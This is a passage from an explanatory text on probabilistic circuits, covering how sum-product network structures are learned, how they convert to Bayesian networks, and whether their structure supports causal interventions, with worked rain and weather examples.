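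The learned structure also depends on the settings. In the open-source library SPFlow, users can replace both the clustering method and the independence test. By default, SPFlow uses k-means and does not cluster blocks of fewer than 100 rows. LearnSPN always returns a tree, so two branches with the same subnetwork need separate copies of it.

### Learning a graph and its circuit together

Lowd and Domingos's 2008 algorithm learns a Bayesian network and keeps an arithmetic circuit for it up to date. It starts with a network without arrows, whose circuit is a product of single-variable distributions. Each variable's conditional probabilities form a decision tree, which splits on the values of other variables one at a time and so can express context-specific independence. At each step the algorithm scores possible ways to add one split to a tree. The score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm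 of the probability the model gives to the data, minus a penalty for each edge and each parameter of the circuit.

For the 1,000 days in two towns, letting X2 depend on X1 raises the log-likelihood by 193 nats. After nodes with only one child are removed, the circuit grows from 14 edges to 20 and from four parameters to six. The change is worthwhile if the penalties for the six added edges and two added parameters total less than 193. Letting X1 depend on X2 gives the same gain and the same penalties, so the same tie occurs as in LearnSPN. Here the two learners also produce the same circuit.

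The penalty matters more in larger networks. To make one variable depend on another, the algorithm has to copy the part of the circuit between them, once for each value of the new parent. Two changes that improve the fit equally can therefore enlarge the circuit by very different amounts, and the algorithm chooses the one that adds less.

*Learning Markov Networks With Arithmetic Circuits* (Lowd and Rooshenas, 2013) extended the idea to undirected models with an algorithm called ACMN. Its models consist of weighted conditions such as "X1 is 1, X3 is 0 and X8 is 1". The algorithm starts with conditions on single variables. At each step it takes an existing condition and adds two more specific ones, one that also requires another variable to be 1 and one that requires it to be 0. ACMN had a better test likelihood than the Bayesian-network version on eight of 12 standard data sets and tied on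 one.

Neither algorithm uses latent variables, so every sum in the circuit separates cases by the values of observed variables. This makes the circuit easier to interpret but limits the model. In the same experiments, latent tree models, in which hidden variables form a tree above the observed ones, fitted three of the 12 data sets better than ACMN. For one of these, Book, the latent tree's circuit had 1,428 edges, while the circuits of ACMN and its predecessor each had more than a million.

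### Combining the two

Rooshenas and Lowd's 2014 algorithm, ID-SPN, uses both kinds of interaction. It starts with a single arithmetic circuit that ACMN learns from all the data. It then tries to replace circuits with products of smaller ones by splitting the variables, or with sums of smaller ones by clustering the rows, as LearnSPN does. It keeps a replacement if it improves the fit to the training data. The result has mixtures at the top and Markov networks over observed variables at the bottom.

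They tested it on 20 data sets with between 16 and 1,556 binary variables. It had a higher average test likelihood than LearnSPN on all 20, and than ACMN on 17, including one where the two averages are equal to two decimal places. The table's counts include only statistically significant differences.

| ID-SPN compared with | ID-SPN better | ID-SPN worse |
|---|---|---|
| LearnSPN | 11 | 0 |
| ACMN | 17 | 3 |
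| Mixtures of trees | 15 | 1 |
| Latent tree models (18 data sets) | 17 | 0 |
| Bayesian networks without a limit on inference cost | 13 | 4 |

The result in the last row was the most surprising at the time, because those Bayesian networks could use structures that make exact inference infeasible. LearnSPN alone was never significantly better than they were, and was significantly worse on six data sets. Rooshenas and Lowd also noted that mixtures of trees, in which each component has a few direct edges, were often second best. They concluded that the most effective models need both kinds of interaction.

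### What a likelihood score can show

Test likelihood measures how much probability a model gives to data it did not see in training. It depends only on the distribution, so two circuits that represent the same distribution get the same score, however different their graphs are. For example, the three decompositions of the rain table in the previous section would have the same test likelihood.

Models with similar scores can also have different distributions. Lowd and Rooshenas drew samples from the Bayesian networks and compared the probabilities that the Bayesian and Markov networks gave them. On the 20 Newsgroups data, the average test scores differed by only 0.09 nats, but the distributions were about 10 nats apart, so a typical sample from the Bayesian network was roughly 25,000 times as probable under that network as under the Markov network. The circuits can also differ in size. On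 MSNBC, a data set of 17 variables, the scores were equal to two decimals, but one circuit had 349,000 edges and the other had two million.

A cruder search can also score about as well. *A Minimalistic Approach to Sum-Product Network Learning for Real Applications* (Krakovna and Looks, 2016) simplifies LearnSPN's clustering step so that it only tries to divide the rows in two. On most of the 20 data sets its log-likelihoods were close to LearnSPN's, and on the slowest data set learning took two minutes instead of eight hours. It did much worse on a few, most clearly on Ad, where its log-likelihood was −49.2 against LearnSPN's −22.

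Likelihood is better evidence against a structure than for one. On the Plants data, latent tree models scored −16.39 and ID-SPN −12.54, so on average ID-SPN gave a test row about 47 times as much probability. The learned latent trees clearly missed much of the dependence in those data. But ID-SPN's higher score doesn't show that its clusters or edges are real. The data may contain both natural groups and direct dependences, or a mixed model may simply be easier for a greedy algorithm to fit. We can't tell which from this comparison, because no graph is known to have generated the data.

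### Structures chosen before seeing the data

Many recent circuits have a structure that is not learned from data. Poon and Domingos's first networks for images had a fixed architecture, and Dennis and Ventura showed in 2012 that learning the architecture from data worked better. But *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2024) reports that a large enough collection of random structures can do about as well as a learned one.

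The usual method is a random region graph. A computer might divide 16 variables at random into two groups of eight, divide each of these into two groups of four, and so on. It then gives each group an array of, say, ten distributions. Products combine each of the ten distributions for one half with each of the ten for the other half, and each sum above them has a weight for each of the 100 products. Such regular layers run efficiently on graphics processors. Sidheekh and Natarajan report that combining a layer's sums and products into a single tensor operation made training up to a hundred times faster.

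The two groups of eight variables can still be dependent after the random division. In the example, the weighted sum over 100 products can represent up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of mutual information between them. The structure therefore limits how much dependence can cross each division, but the divisions do not depend on the data. In these models the graph is an architecture, like the number of layers in a neural network. Only the trained weights contain information about the domain, and a different random division would have produced different weights.

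### Searching over whole structures

LearnSPN never revises a split, so an early mistake affects everything below it. Sidheekh and Natarajan describe most structure learners as heuristics without a solid theoretical basis. Whole structures are easier to compare when the circuits are deterministic. *Learning Selective Sum-Product Networks* (2014) points out that the best weights for these circuits are simple frequencies in the data, so every candidate structure has an exact score for its overall fit. More recently, researchers found an exact way to average the fit over all possible weights, which lets them compare structures by how probable they make the data.

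In *SymCircuit*, Ju (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to generate whole circuits. It writes each circuit as a sequence of symbols from the root down, and a grammar ensures that every circuit is smooth and decomposable. The transformer was first trained to imitate circuits from LearnSPN, then trained with reinforcement learning to generate circuits with a higher likelihood.

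On NLTCS, a survey with 16 binary variables, its test score rose from −6.229 after imitation to −6.105, still slightly below LearnSPN's −6.093. On Plants, with 69 variables, it had reached −15.77 when Ju reported the results, far below LearnSPN's −12.98, though training had not finished. Generating complete structures has not yet beaten LearnSPN, a greedy algorithm from 2013, on these two data sets.

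Ju sampled ten circuits for NLTCS and divided the uncertainty in their predictions by source. Differences between structures accounted for 85.1% of the variance, uncertainty in the leaves for 13.8%, and uncertainty in the sums' weights for only 1.1%. The data therefore determined the weights within a given structure well, but the network still produced structures that led to different predictions, which is the more interesting result for someone inspecting a circuit.

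These percentages probably overstate how uncertain the structure is. Ju's training settings made the network spread its probability over far more structures than Bayes' rule would justify given 16,181 rows. The paper's structural variance of 0.324 cannot be the variance of probabilities that its formula defines, because ten numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a sample variance above 0.28. It may be a variance of log-probabilities, in which case the circuits' predictions typically differ by a factor of about 1.8.

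All ten circuits came from one network trained on one data set, so this does not test stability across samples either. A direct test would generate several data sets from a known circuit, learn a structure from each, and compare the results with each other and with the original. The data would have to determine the known circuit's components, as in the example of three towns with two types of day. Otherwise even a perfect learner could return a different structure each time, as with the two towns. Ju's experiments and the benchmark comparisons of 2013 and 2014 used real data, so they could not show whether an algorithm recovers a known structure.

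## Can a circuit be turned back into a graphical model?

We can turn any smooth and decomposable circuit over finite variables into a Bayesian network for the same distribution. The general methods all add hidden variables, but they differ in how many they add and which arrows they draw. A circuit learned from data has no original network to compare the results with, so it helps to start with a circuit built from a known network.

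### From a network to a circuit

Suppose a town has either a front or high pressure on each of three days. The two patterns are equally likely on the first day, and each later day repeats the previous day's pattern with probability 0.8. On any day, the town is wet with probability 0.9 under a front and 0.1 under high pressure. As a Bayesian network, this hidden Markov model has five arrows. Two join the hidden patterns in a chain, and one goes from each day's pattern to that day's rain.

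Variable elimination is the standard way to compute a probability from such a network, and is the method we used for the mice. A compiler follows the same steps but records each addition and multiplication as a node instead of working out a number. Let F1, F2 and F3 be the distributions of rain on each day under a front, and G1, G2 and G3 those under high pressure. Starting from the last day, elimination gives

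U3 = 0.8 × F3 + 0.2 × G3
V3 = 0.2 × F3 + 0.8 × G3
U2 = 0.8 × F2 × U3 + 0.2 × G2 × V3
V2 = 0.2 × F2 × U3 + 0.8 × G2 × V3
root = 0.5 × F1 × U2 + 0.5 × G1 × V2.

U3 is the distribution of rain on day 3 if day 2 had a front, and V3 is the same distribution if day 2 had high pressure. U2 and V2 cover days 2 and 3 together and depend on the pattern on day 1. For three wet days, the root's value is about 0.25, twice the value for three independent days. The finished circuit doesn't mark U2 and V2 as belonging to the same hidden variable.

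*Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (2022) also describes two other ways to compile a network. One encodes the network as a logical formula with weights and compiles the formula. The other compiles each table separately and combines the results from the bottom up.

### One hidden variable for every sum

Zhao and colleagues gave a method for the opposite direction in 2015:

1. Put the circuit into normal form. It must be smooth and decomposable, the weights at each sum must add up to 1, and any sum over a single variable becomes a leaf.
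2. Create a hidden variable for each remaining sum, with the sum's weights as its probabilities.
3. Draw an arrow from each hidden variable to every observed variable in the sum's scope.
4. Build the conditional probabilities of each observed variable from the part of the circuit that has this variable in its scope. A product has only one child with the variable in its scope, so we can remove the product and connect its parents directly to that child.

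The fourth step produces an algebraic decision diagram, a graph that represents a function of several discrete variables. Each inner node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for each of its values, and each bottom node holds a number. To look up a value, we start at the top and follow the edges that match the variables' values. The diagram can skip variables that make no difference in a particular case, unlike a table, and can use the same part in several places, unlike a decision tree.

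The paper's example is a circuit with unnormalised weights. With a and ā as the indicators for X1, and b and b̄ for X2, it is

10 × (6a + 4ā) × (6b + 14b̄) + 6 × (6a + 4ā) × (2b + 8b̄) + 9 × (9a + ā) × (2b + 8b̄).

With all indicators at 1, the three branches are 2,000, 600 and 900, which add up to 3,500. Normalising gives the following mixture.

| Branch | Total | Weight | P(X1 true) | P(X2 true) |
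|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4/7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 600 | 6/35 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 900 | 9/35 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The Bayesian network has one hidden variable H with three states, and arrows from H to X1 and X2. In the diagram for X1, states 1 and 2 lead to the same 0.6 because those two branches of the circuit share the sum 6a + 4ā. In the diagram for X2, states 2 and 3 share the 0.2. The network and the circuit both give a probability of about 0.17 (594/3,500) that X1 and X2 are true.

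To get the circuit back, we apply variable elimination to this network. Both diagrams begin with H, so multiplying them gives a diagram that also begins with H, and each state of H leads to a product of one leaf for X1 and one for X2. Summing out H replaces it with a sum node whose weights are 4/7, 6/35 and 9/35. The result is the normal form of the circuit, without the original weights 10, 6 and 9, which the normalisation in step 1 discarded.

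In general, the diagram for each observed variable is a piece of the circuit with the products removed, so it can't be larger than the circuit. With N observed variables, the network has size O(N × circuit size), and converting the circuit and recovering it both take time of the same order. The paper's abstract calls the conversion linear, which is true if N stays fixed.

This bound shows that a Bayesian network using algebraic decision diagrams avoids an exponential increase in size over a sum-product network for the same distribution, correcting a common belief that some distributions make this increase unavoidable. The increase does occur for some distributions if the Bayesian network stores its probabilities in tables or decision trees.

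### What the two-layer graph leaves out

The network has only two layers, however deep the circuit is, with hidden variables at the top and observed variables at the bottom. The diagrams hold most of the circuit's information about independence.

The three-town circuit from the section on hidden variables shows this. Its two sums become the variables K (front or high pressure) and T (warm or cold front). K has arrows to all three towns, and T has arrows to the first two. The diagram for the first town tests K, and if there is high pressure, the town is dry. It tests T only if there is a front. The diagrams therefore imply that the first two towns are independent given high pressure alone, but the graph shows only that they are independent given both K and T.

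If the circuit's root is a sum, the graph implies no independence among the observed variables by themselves, just like the complete graph. The root's hidden variable has an arrow to every observed variable, so any two observed variables share a parent that is never observed, and no set of other observed variables can d-separate them.

Arrows between observed variables also disappear. Compiling X1 → X2 for the rain table gives a circuit whose root splits on X1, the first town's weather. The network converted from this circuit has the same distribution, but a hidden variable with arrows to both X1 and X2 replaces the arrow between them. X1 is an exact copy of the hidden variable.

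If sums and products alternate in a circuit of height K, the resulting network has treewidth at least ⌊K/2⌋. The longest path from the root to a leaf contains at least ⌊K/2⌋ sums, so the variable at its end has at least that many hidden parents. The moral graph joins all these parents to one another and to their child, which gives the bound. A circuit of height 40 gives a network with treewidth 20 or more. Standard inference on that network would need tables with about two million entries, while the circuit computes the same answer in one pass.

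The bound applies only to the networks that this construction builds. Zhao and colleagues say that other methods might give smaller treewidths, as the weather chain shows. If we extend the chain to 21 days and convert its circuit, the last day's rain has 39 hidden parents, so the treewidth is at least 39. But the hidden Markov model we compiled is a tree, with treewidth 1. A deep circuit therefore isn't evidence that the distribution needs a complicated graphical model.

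### Arrows between hidden variables

Peharz and colleagues build a different network, in which hidden variables can also depend on one another. Each hidden variable has arrows from the hidden variables of all the sums above it and to every observed variable in its scope. In the three-town example, this adds an arrow from K to T. The table for T uses the weights of T's sum when there is a front and those of the twin sum when there is high pressure. If the twin weights always equal the ordinary weights, the hidden variables are independent of one another, and removing the arrows between them gives the two-layer graph of Zhao and colleagues. Since the twin weights don't affect the observed distribution, both networks fit the data equally well.

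On the three-day chain, this method gives five hidden variables and 17 arrows, while the original network had three hidden variables and five arrows. Butz and colleagues designed their algorithm, SPN2BN, to do better on circuits like this one. It makes what they call a compilation assumption, treating the circuit as if it had been compiled from a Bayesian network by variable elimination, from the last variables to the first, and some of the variables had then been summed out.

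This assumption is why sums are grouped by scope and depth, as in the section on hidden variables. Each group, called a sum-region, gets one hidden variable. In the chain, the sum-regions are {root}, {U2, V2} and {U3, V3}.

SPN2BN also draws fewer arrows, because it makes a sum a parent of a node only if some of the sum's branches can reach that node or its twin and others can't. Both branches of the root lead to U3 and V3, so SPN2BN draws no arrow from the first day's pattern to the third day's. It returns the original hidden Markov model, apart from the names of the hidden variables.

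This success depends on how the circuit is written. U3 and V3 cover only the rain on day 3, so we can replace them with single leaves that assign "wet" probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26, respectively. The distribution doesn't change, but SPN2BN now finds only two hidden variables. The normal form used by Zhao and colleagues requires this replacement.

The rule for drawing arrows also needs the grouping. If each sum has its own variable, U3's variable is not in general independent of the root's given those of U2 and V2, although Butz and colleagues, who illustrate the rule this way, state that it is. Suppose U2's variable is in the state for a front and V2's is in the state for high pressure. If day 1 had a front, the circuit goes through U2 to U3, whose weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If day 1 had high pressure, it goes through V2 to V3 and bypasses U3, so U3's variable takes its twin weights, which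 may be 0.5 and 0.5. U3's variable therefore still depends on day 1. If U2 and V2 share one variable, that variable is the actual pattern on day 2, and day 1 has no further effect on day 3.

### A round trip adds arrows

Butz and colleagues prove that, under the compilation assumption, SPN2BN returns the moral closure of the network that was compiled. To form the moral closure, we list the variables so that parents come before their children. Wherever two parents of the same child have no arrow between them, we add one from the earlier parent to the later one, and we repeat this until every such pair is joined.

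Their example has the arrows A → B, B → E, C → D and D → E. With the order A, B, C, D, E, the parents of E are B and D, so we add B → D. D now has the parents B and C, so we also add B → C. The round trip turns four arrows into six. In the original graph, A and B are independent of C and D when E is unobserved, but the new graph no longer shows this. The result also depends on the order. With C, D, A, B, E, we would instead add D → B and D → A.

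The extra arrows come from the calculation. Summing out E leaves a table over B and D, and summing out D leaves a table over B and C. The circuit therefore has one sum over C for each value of B. Both sums have the same weights, because C doesn't depend on B in this network. The arrow B → C means only that the circuit repeats this part of the calculation for each value of B.

A second round trip changes nothing, because every pair of parents is already joined. This property, called idempotence, means that repeated conversion can't make the network grow beyond its moral closure. By contrast, the paper finds that the networks of Zhao and colleagues and of Peharz and colleagues keep growing. If the original network has no unjoined parents, as in a hidden Markov model, even the first round trip returns it unchanged.

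Butz and colleagues also claim that SPN2BN always returns a minimal I-map, in which every arrow is needed, but this is false for their own example. Without B → C, the six-arrow graph still contains all four original arrows. Adding arrows to an I-map gives another I-map as long as no directed cycle appears, so the five-arrow graph is an I-map and the six-arrow graph is not minimal. The same argument applies whenever the round trip adds an arrow.

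The proof fails at one step. It assumes that some arrow is superfluous, considers two branches that lead to a sum and its twin, and concludes that the arrow must matter because the relevant weights "can be different". That conclusion follows only if the weights are different, and in the compiled example they are equal. The three-town circuit is another counterexample if its twin weights are equal, which Peharz and colleagues call a natural choice. In that case SPN2BN still draws the arrow from K to T, although it is superfluous.

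The theorem does hold when the relevant weights differ, as they almost always will in a circuit learned from data. But the graph can still mislead a reader. If a learner estimated the two sums over C from separate groups of rows, their weights would differ slightly by chance. Representing the learned distribution exactly would then require the arrow B → C, even though B and C are independent in the process that produced the data.

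### One hidden variable for every split

*Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a conversion that doesn't assume the circuit came from a network. The circuit must be structured-decomposable, meaning that all products with the same scope split that scope in the same way. A binary tree called a vtree then describes all the splits, from the full set of variables at the root to single variables at the leaves.

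The Bayesian network has the same shape as the vtree. Each inner node of the vtree becomes a hidden variable whose states are the products with that node's scope. The probability of a state given its parent's state is the weight on the edge between the two products, or zero if no edge connects them. A circuit over n observed variables gives n − 1 hidden ones.

If we write the high-pressure branch of the three-town circuit as (d1 × d2) × d3, every product over all three towns separates the third town from the other two. The top variable has two states, front and high pressure, and arrows to the third town and to a second hidden variable. The second variable has three states, warm front, cold front and "both towns dry", and under high pressure it is always in the last. The method needs no twin sums, because days without a front have their own state.

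Here is what each method makes of the three-day chain.

| Network | Hidden variables | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Original hidden Markov model | 3 | 5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, after merging U3 and V3 into leaves | 3 | 7 |
| Peharz and colleagues | 5 | 17 |
| Butz and colleagues | 3 | 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 4 |

All five networks give the same probabilities for the rain. In the second row, one of the three hidden variables belongs to the first day and two belong to the second, so they are not the original three.

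The networks of Zhang and colleagues are trees, so their treewidth is 1 however deep the circuit is. More complex circuits instead need variables with more states. If no scope has more than h products, the circuit has size O(nh²), and the network's tables are about as large. Zhang and colleagues also use the tree to rebuild any structured-decomposable circuit with depth proportional to log n and size O(nh³). The rebuilt circuit has the same distribution, but its treewidth bound under the two-layer construction would be much lower.

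Many circuits are not structured-decomposable. A simple example is an equal mixture of two products, where one separates X1 from X2 and X3 and the other separates X3 from X1 and X2. LearnSPN often produces such circuits, because it tests for independence separately within each cluster of rows.

Circuits with a random architecture, by contrast, can easily meet the condition. If the whole circuit uses one random division of the variables, the converted network's graph is that division.

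### Keeping variables and sums in one graph

*Sum-Product Graphical Models* (Desana and Schnörr, 2017) combines the two kinds of graph instead of converting between them. Desana and Schnörr object that methods like the two-layer network hide context-specific independences inside the tables, which are as hard to read as a sum-product network. Their graphs have sum nodes, product nodes and variable nodes, and the arrows of the variable nodes work as in a tree-shaped Bayesian network.

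In Desana and Schnörr's main example, the variable Z decides how A, B, C and D are related. If Z = 0, B, C and D each depend only on A. If Z = 1, they form the chain A → B → C → D. In both cases E depends on D. An ordinary graphical model has to allow for both patterns at once, and they treat B, C and D given A and Z as a single table. With binary variables this table has 28 free parameters, although the two patterns need only six each. The combined graph has a sum node labelled Z with one branch for each pattern, and both branches lead to the same node for E.

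Such a graph is a mixture of trees that share parts. The number of trees can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, but the computation for a marginal query grows at most quadratically. Desana and Schnörr also wrote a learning algorithm that begins with the best single tree and adds trees that differ from it in a few edges. It had the best result on six of 20 data sets in a comparison with seven other methods.

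Converting one of these graphs into a sum-product network loses the distinction between variable nodes and sums labelled with a context variable such as Z. Each variable node becomes a group of sums, one for each state of the nearest variable above it, and the labelled sums become ordinary sums too. The opposite conversion is always possible, since we can replace each indicator with a variable node that takes the indicated value with certainty. But the new graph has no arrows between variables, so it is no easier to read than the circuit.

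Desana and Schnörr's rule for reading independences from the combined graph needs correcting. Under this rule, two variables are independent if and only if no directed path leads from one to the other. Converting the rain circuit with three types of day gives a graph with no directed path between the two towns, so they would be independent under the rule. But both towns are wet on 40% of days, whereas independence would give 25%. The rule leaves out the dependence that comes from averaging over an unobserved choice, and the dependence between two children of the same parent. A safe procedure is to fix the choice at every sum, which leaves a single tree, and then apply ordinary d-separation to that tree. The independences found this way hold only given those choices.

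More recently, Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Transparency in Sum-Product Network Decompilation*, examined how transparent and how useful for causal questions the converted Bayesian networks are, and proposed a new algorithm to address the limitations they found. *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models* converts a sum-product network into a tree of context-specific independences instead of a Bayesian network. Its algorithm, ExSPN, extracts the independences from the circuit and approximates the context in which each one holds. The tree shows these contexts explicitly, but because they are approximate, it describes the circuit less exactly than the conversions above.

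## Can the structure be read as cause and effect?

Zhao and colleagues suggest at the end of their 2015 paper that the Bayesian networks they obtain from sum-product networks could help people study causal relationships between the observed variables. To judge this suggestion, we need to know what a network implies when someone changes one of its variables.

### Seeing and doing

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it. Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network in which an arrow also means that one variable directly influences another. To compute the effect of do(X = x), we delete all the arrows into X, fix X at x and leave the tables of the other variables unchanged. This removes the factor P(X | its parents) from the factorisation.

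Conditioning on X = x keeps every factor and selects only the cases in which X happened to be x. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses aspirin to illustrate the difference between seeing and doing. How often people take aspirin when they have a headache is a question about seeing, while whether taking one now would relieve the headache is about doing.

In the mouse example from the first section, the breeders modify either both parents or neither, so each extra gram in the father goes with an extra half gram in the mother on the best straight-line fit, and therefore with an extra 0.75 grams in their offspring. If somebody instead fattens the father by one gram, the arrow from the modification to his weight no longer applies. The mother's weight stays the same, so the offspring gain only 0.5 grams.

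If no arrows point into X, there are none to delete, so intervening on X gives the same probabilities as conditioning on it. The two also agree when we set several variables at once, as long as all their parents are among them.

### Making it rain in one town

Suppose a pilot can make it rain in the first town by seeding clouds. In the rain table, the second town is wet on 80% of the days when the first is, so conditioning on X1 = 1 gives 0.8 in every network that fits the table. But the probability of rain in the second town after the pilot intervenes depends on the network.

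| Network | Arrow that do(X1 = 1) deletes | Chance of rain in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 | none | 0.8 |
| X2 → X1 | X2 → X1 | 0.5 |
| X1 ← H → X2 | H → X1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows the network that Zhao and colleagues' conversion produces, which has a hidden variable H. Deleting H → X1 disconnects the towns, so the second town keeps its overall 50% chance of rain. All three networks fit the table exactly, so we cannot use data on the two towns to tell them apart.

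If there may be both a hidden common cause and a direct influence, even more answers are possible. Seeding changes nothing on the half of days when the first town would have been wet anyway. The days in that half when the second town is also wet make up 40% of all days. For the other half, the table doesn't show whether the second town would be wet after seeding. It might be wet on none of those days or on all of them, so its overall chance of rain with seeding can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

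The Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Elias Bareinboim and colleagues implies that observational probabilities almost never determine all the interventional ones. *A Taxonomy for Inference in Causal Model Families* (2021) uses this theorem as background for its discussion of sum-product networks.

### Variables without children

Papantonis and Belle (2020) prove in *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models* that the third row of the table holds for converted networks in general. If no arrow leaves a variable, intervening on it doesn't change the distribution of any other variable. In the networks of Zhao and colleagues, no arrow leaves an observed variable, so intervening on observed variables doesn't change the marginal probabilities of the others. The other conversions in the previous section have the same limitation, because their arrows also start only at hidden variables.

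Determinism doesn't help. Papantonis and Belle prove the same result for a conversion designed for selective, or deterministic, sum-product networks.

The theorem is about what the converted network implies, so it isn't evidence that the variables have no effect on one another. *Interventional Sum-Product Networks* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody has proved a better conversion impossible. But a better conversion would still need outside information, because the rain circuit is the same whether it came from X1 → X2 or from a hidden common cause.

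Papantonis and Belle also studied probabilistic sentential decision diagrams. These are deterministic circuits whose sums separate cases by logical conditions on the observed variables, so they have no unnamed mixture components. In the paper's example, students choose among four courses under several rules. One rule is that anyone who takes Artificial Intelligence must also take Probability. The conversion uses one hidden variable that contains a student's whole selection, and each course variable takes its value from that selection. Other nodes represent logical combinations such as "Probability and Artificial Intelligence".

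Intervening on one course again leaves the others unchanged, which here contradicts the rules. In the example, 18% of students don't take Probability. If we set Artificial Intelligence to "taken" for everyone, 18% still don't take Probability, even though the circuit gives probability zero to taking Artificial Intelligence without Probability.

Intervening on the combination nodes changes other nodes, but the paper's theorem for this case is wrong as printed. It equates P(Y = y | do(X = x)) with P(Y = y, X = x). Summed over the values of Y, the left-hand side must equal 1, but the right-hand side equals P(X = x), which is usually less than 1. For example, 67% of students take both Probability and Artificial Intelligence. Forcing the node for "both" to be true makes the node for "both or neither" true as well, but the theorem gives this a probability of only 0.67. The proof wrongly conditions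 on impossible events and counts the resulting terms as zero.

### Compiling a causal graph

Constructive work adds the missing causal information from another source. *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) compiles a known causal graph into an arithmetic circuit and estimates the parameters from observational data. Each entry in each variable's conditional probability table is a separate input to the circuit, which makes interventions easy to compute. To find P(Y = y | do(X = x)), we set all of X's parameters to 1, set the indicators for x and y, and evaluate the circuit once.

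We have to know which parameters belong to X. The deterministic rain circuit is

0.5 × w1 × (0.8 × w2 + 0.2 × d2) + 0.5 × d1 × (0.2 × w2 + 0.8 × d2).

If the formula comes from X1 → X2, the two 0.5s are the parameters of X1. Setting them to 1, with w1 = w2 = 1 and d1 = d2 = 0, gives 0.8. If the formula comes from the network with a hidden variable H, the 0.5s belong to H. The parameters of X1 are ones and zeros that disappeared when we simplified the formula, since w1 was originally 1 × w1 + 0 × d1 and d1 was 0 × w1 + 1 × d1. Setting these four parameters to 1 turns both expressions into w1 + d1, which equals 1, so the result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The causal information is therefore in the graph and in the record of which input came from which table.

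Even with the graph, the data may not determine the effect of an intervention, because when some variables are hidden, many parameter settings fit the data equally well and may give different effects. An effect is identifiable if all the settings that match the observed distribution give the same value for it. Every effect is identifiable if no hidden variable influences more than one observed variable. In other cases, Pearl's do-calculus can show from the graph whether an effect is identifiable. If the two towns have both a hidden common cause and a direct arrow between them, the effect is not identifiable. A trained circuit would still return some number between 0.4 and 0.9, which could depend on the initial parameters.

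Darwiche's circuits can also be much smaller than the treewidth of the graph suggests. His models put all the randomness into hidden variables, so each observed variable is a fixed function of its parents and its table contains only zeros and ones. Multiplying such a table by itself changes nothing, so the compiler can use copies of it in several places. Given the values of the parents, only one value of the variable contributes to a sum, so the compiler can also sum the variable out separately in each place. Neither step requires the function to be specified. In one family of graphs with about n² variables, the treewidth is n + 1, but the circuits grow only in proportion to n². With n = 100, standard methods would need tables over more than a hundred variables.

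### Adjusting for common causes

A circuit learned from data usually has no inputs that belong to X alone, so we can't apply Darwiche's procedure to it. Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, treat the circuit only as a model of the observed distribution. The causal information comes from a separate diagram, which determines a formula for the effect.

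The best-known formula is back-door adjustment. Suppose the weather service records the type of day, the two types are equally common, and the chance of rain in each town is 0.89 on one type and 0.11 on the other. According to the diagram, the type of day influences both towns and they have no other common cause. Then

P(X2 = 1 | do(X1 = 1)) = Σ P(z) × P(X2 = 1 | X1 = 1, z) = 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.5,

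where the sum is over the types of day z. Conditioning uses the same two chances of rain but weights them by how common each type is on days when the first town is wet. This gives 0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11, or about 0.8.

The sum is easy to compute with two types of day, but with many adjustment variables it has exponentially many terms. Wang and Kwiatkowska prove that computing the formula from a circuit is #P-hard, even if the circuit is deterministic and structured-decomposable. The formula divides by P(X, Z), where Z stands for the adjustment variables. Dividing by a circuit is only easy when the circuit is deterministic, and summing out the other variables to get P(X, Z) can destroy determinism. Wang and Kwiatkowska solve this by requiring marginal determinism, meaning that the branches of each sum involving X or Z remain mutually exclusive even if we know only the values of X and Z.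 The computation then takes polynomial time.

Wang and Kwiatkowska tested this on samples of 1,000 rows from known Bayesian networks, and compared it with estimating the conditional probabilities by counting rows. With four adjustment variables, on the Asia network, counting had an error of 0.014 and the circuits had an error of 0.269. With 13 or more, the circuits were better. On the largest network, with 202 adjustment variables, their error was 0.038, against 0.098 for counting. Counting fails there because hardly any two rows agree on all 202 variables. These errors depend on a correct adjustment set, which Wang and Kwiatkowska took from the known networks. If the diagram were wrong, a circuit that fitted the data perfectly would still give the wrong effect.

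### Learning from experiments

Zečević and colleagues supply a causal graph and also train on data from interventions. In their model, the interventional sum-product network, a neural network receives the graph with the arrows into the variable being intervened on already deleted, and outputs the weights of a sum-product network. The sum-product network then gives the distribution of all the variables after the intervention.

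In one example, age influences eating habits, both influence health, and health influences mobility. When the simulated experiment sets eating habits at random, the trained model correctly changes the distributions of health and mobility but not that of age. The theoretical justification is that the distribution an intervention produces is the same as the one observed in the system afterwards, so the sum-product network only has to fit ordinary distributions, one for each experiment.

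The structure of an interventional sum-product network has no causal meaning of its own, because Zečević and colleagues divided the variables at random. In tests on four data sets with four to eight variables, the model matched simulated experiments more closely than two other neural models did. But it had trained on data from interventions like those in the tests, and Zečević and colleagues note that it has the usual limits on generalising beyond the training data. *χSPN* (2024) extends interventional sum-product networks to data that mix discrete and continuous variables.

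### Correcting a classifier

Han Zhao, first author of the 2015 paper, has since taken a different approach. In *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2026) state that standard circuits do not support tractable causal inference, and they follow Darwiche in compiling a circuit from a causal graph. They assume that the graph is known and there are no hidden common causes. They drew the graph by hand for a collection of celebrity photographs.

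The circuit is part of an image classifier that first predicts attributes, such as the two digits in a picture, and then a class, such as their sum. When a person corrected a wrong attribute, earlier classifiers often left the others unchanged. This one treats the correction as an intervention and uses the circuit to update the other attributes. It then combines the circuit's probabilities with the neural network's predictions.

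On ordinary images, this was about as accurate as five other methods. When the images were turned upside down, the share of digits the neural networks identified fell from over 92% to under 20%. After one correction, the new model predicted the sum 23% more accurately than the next best.

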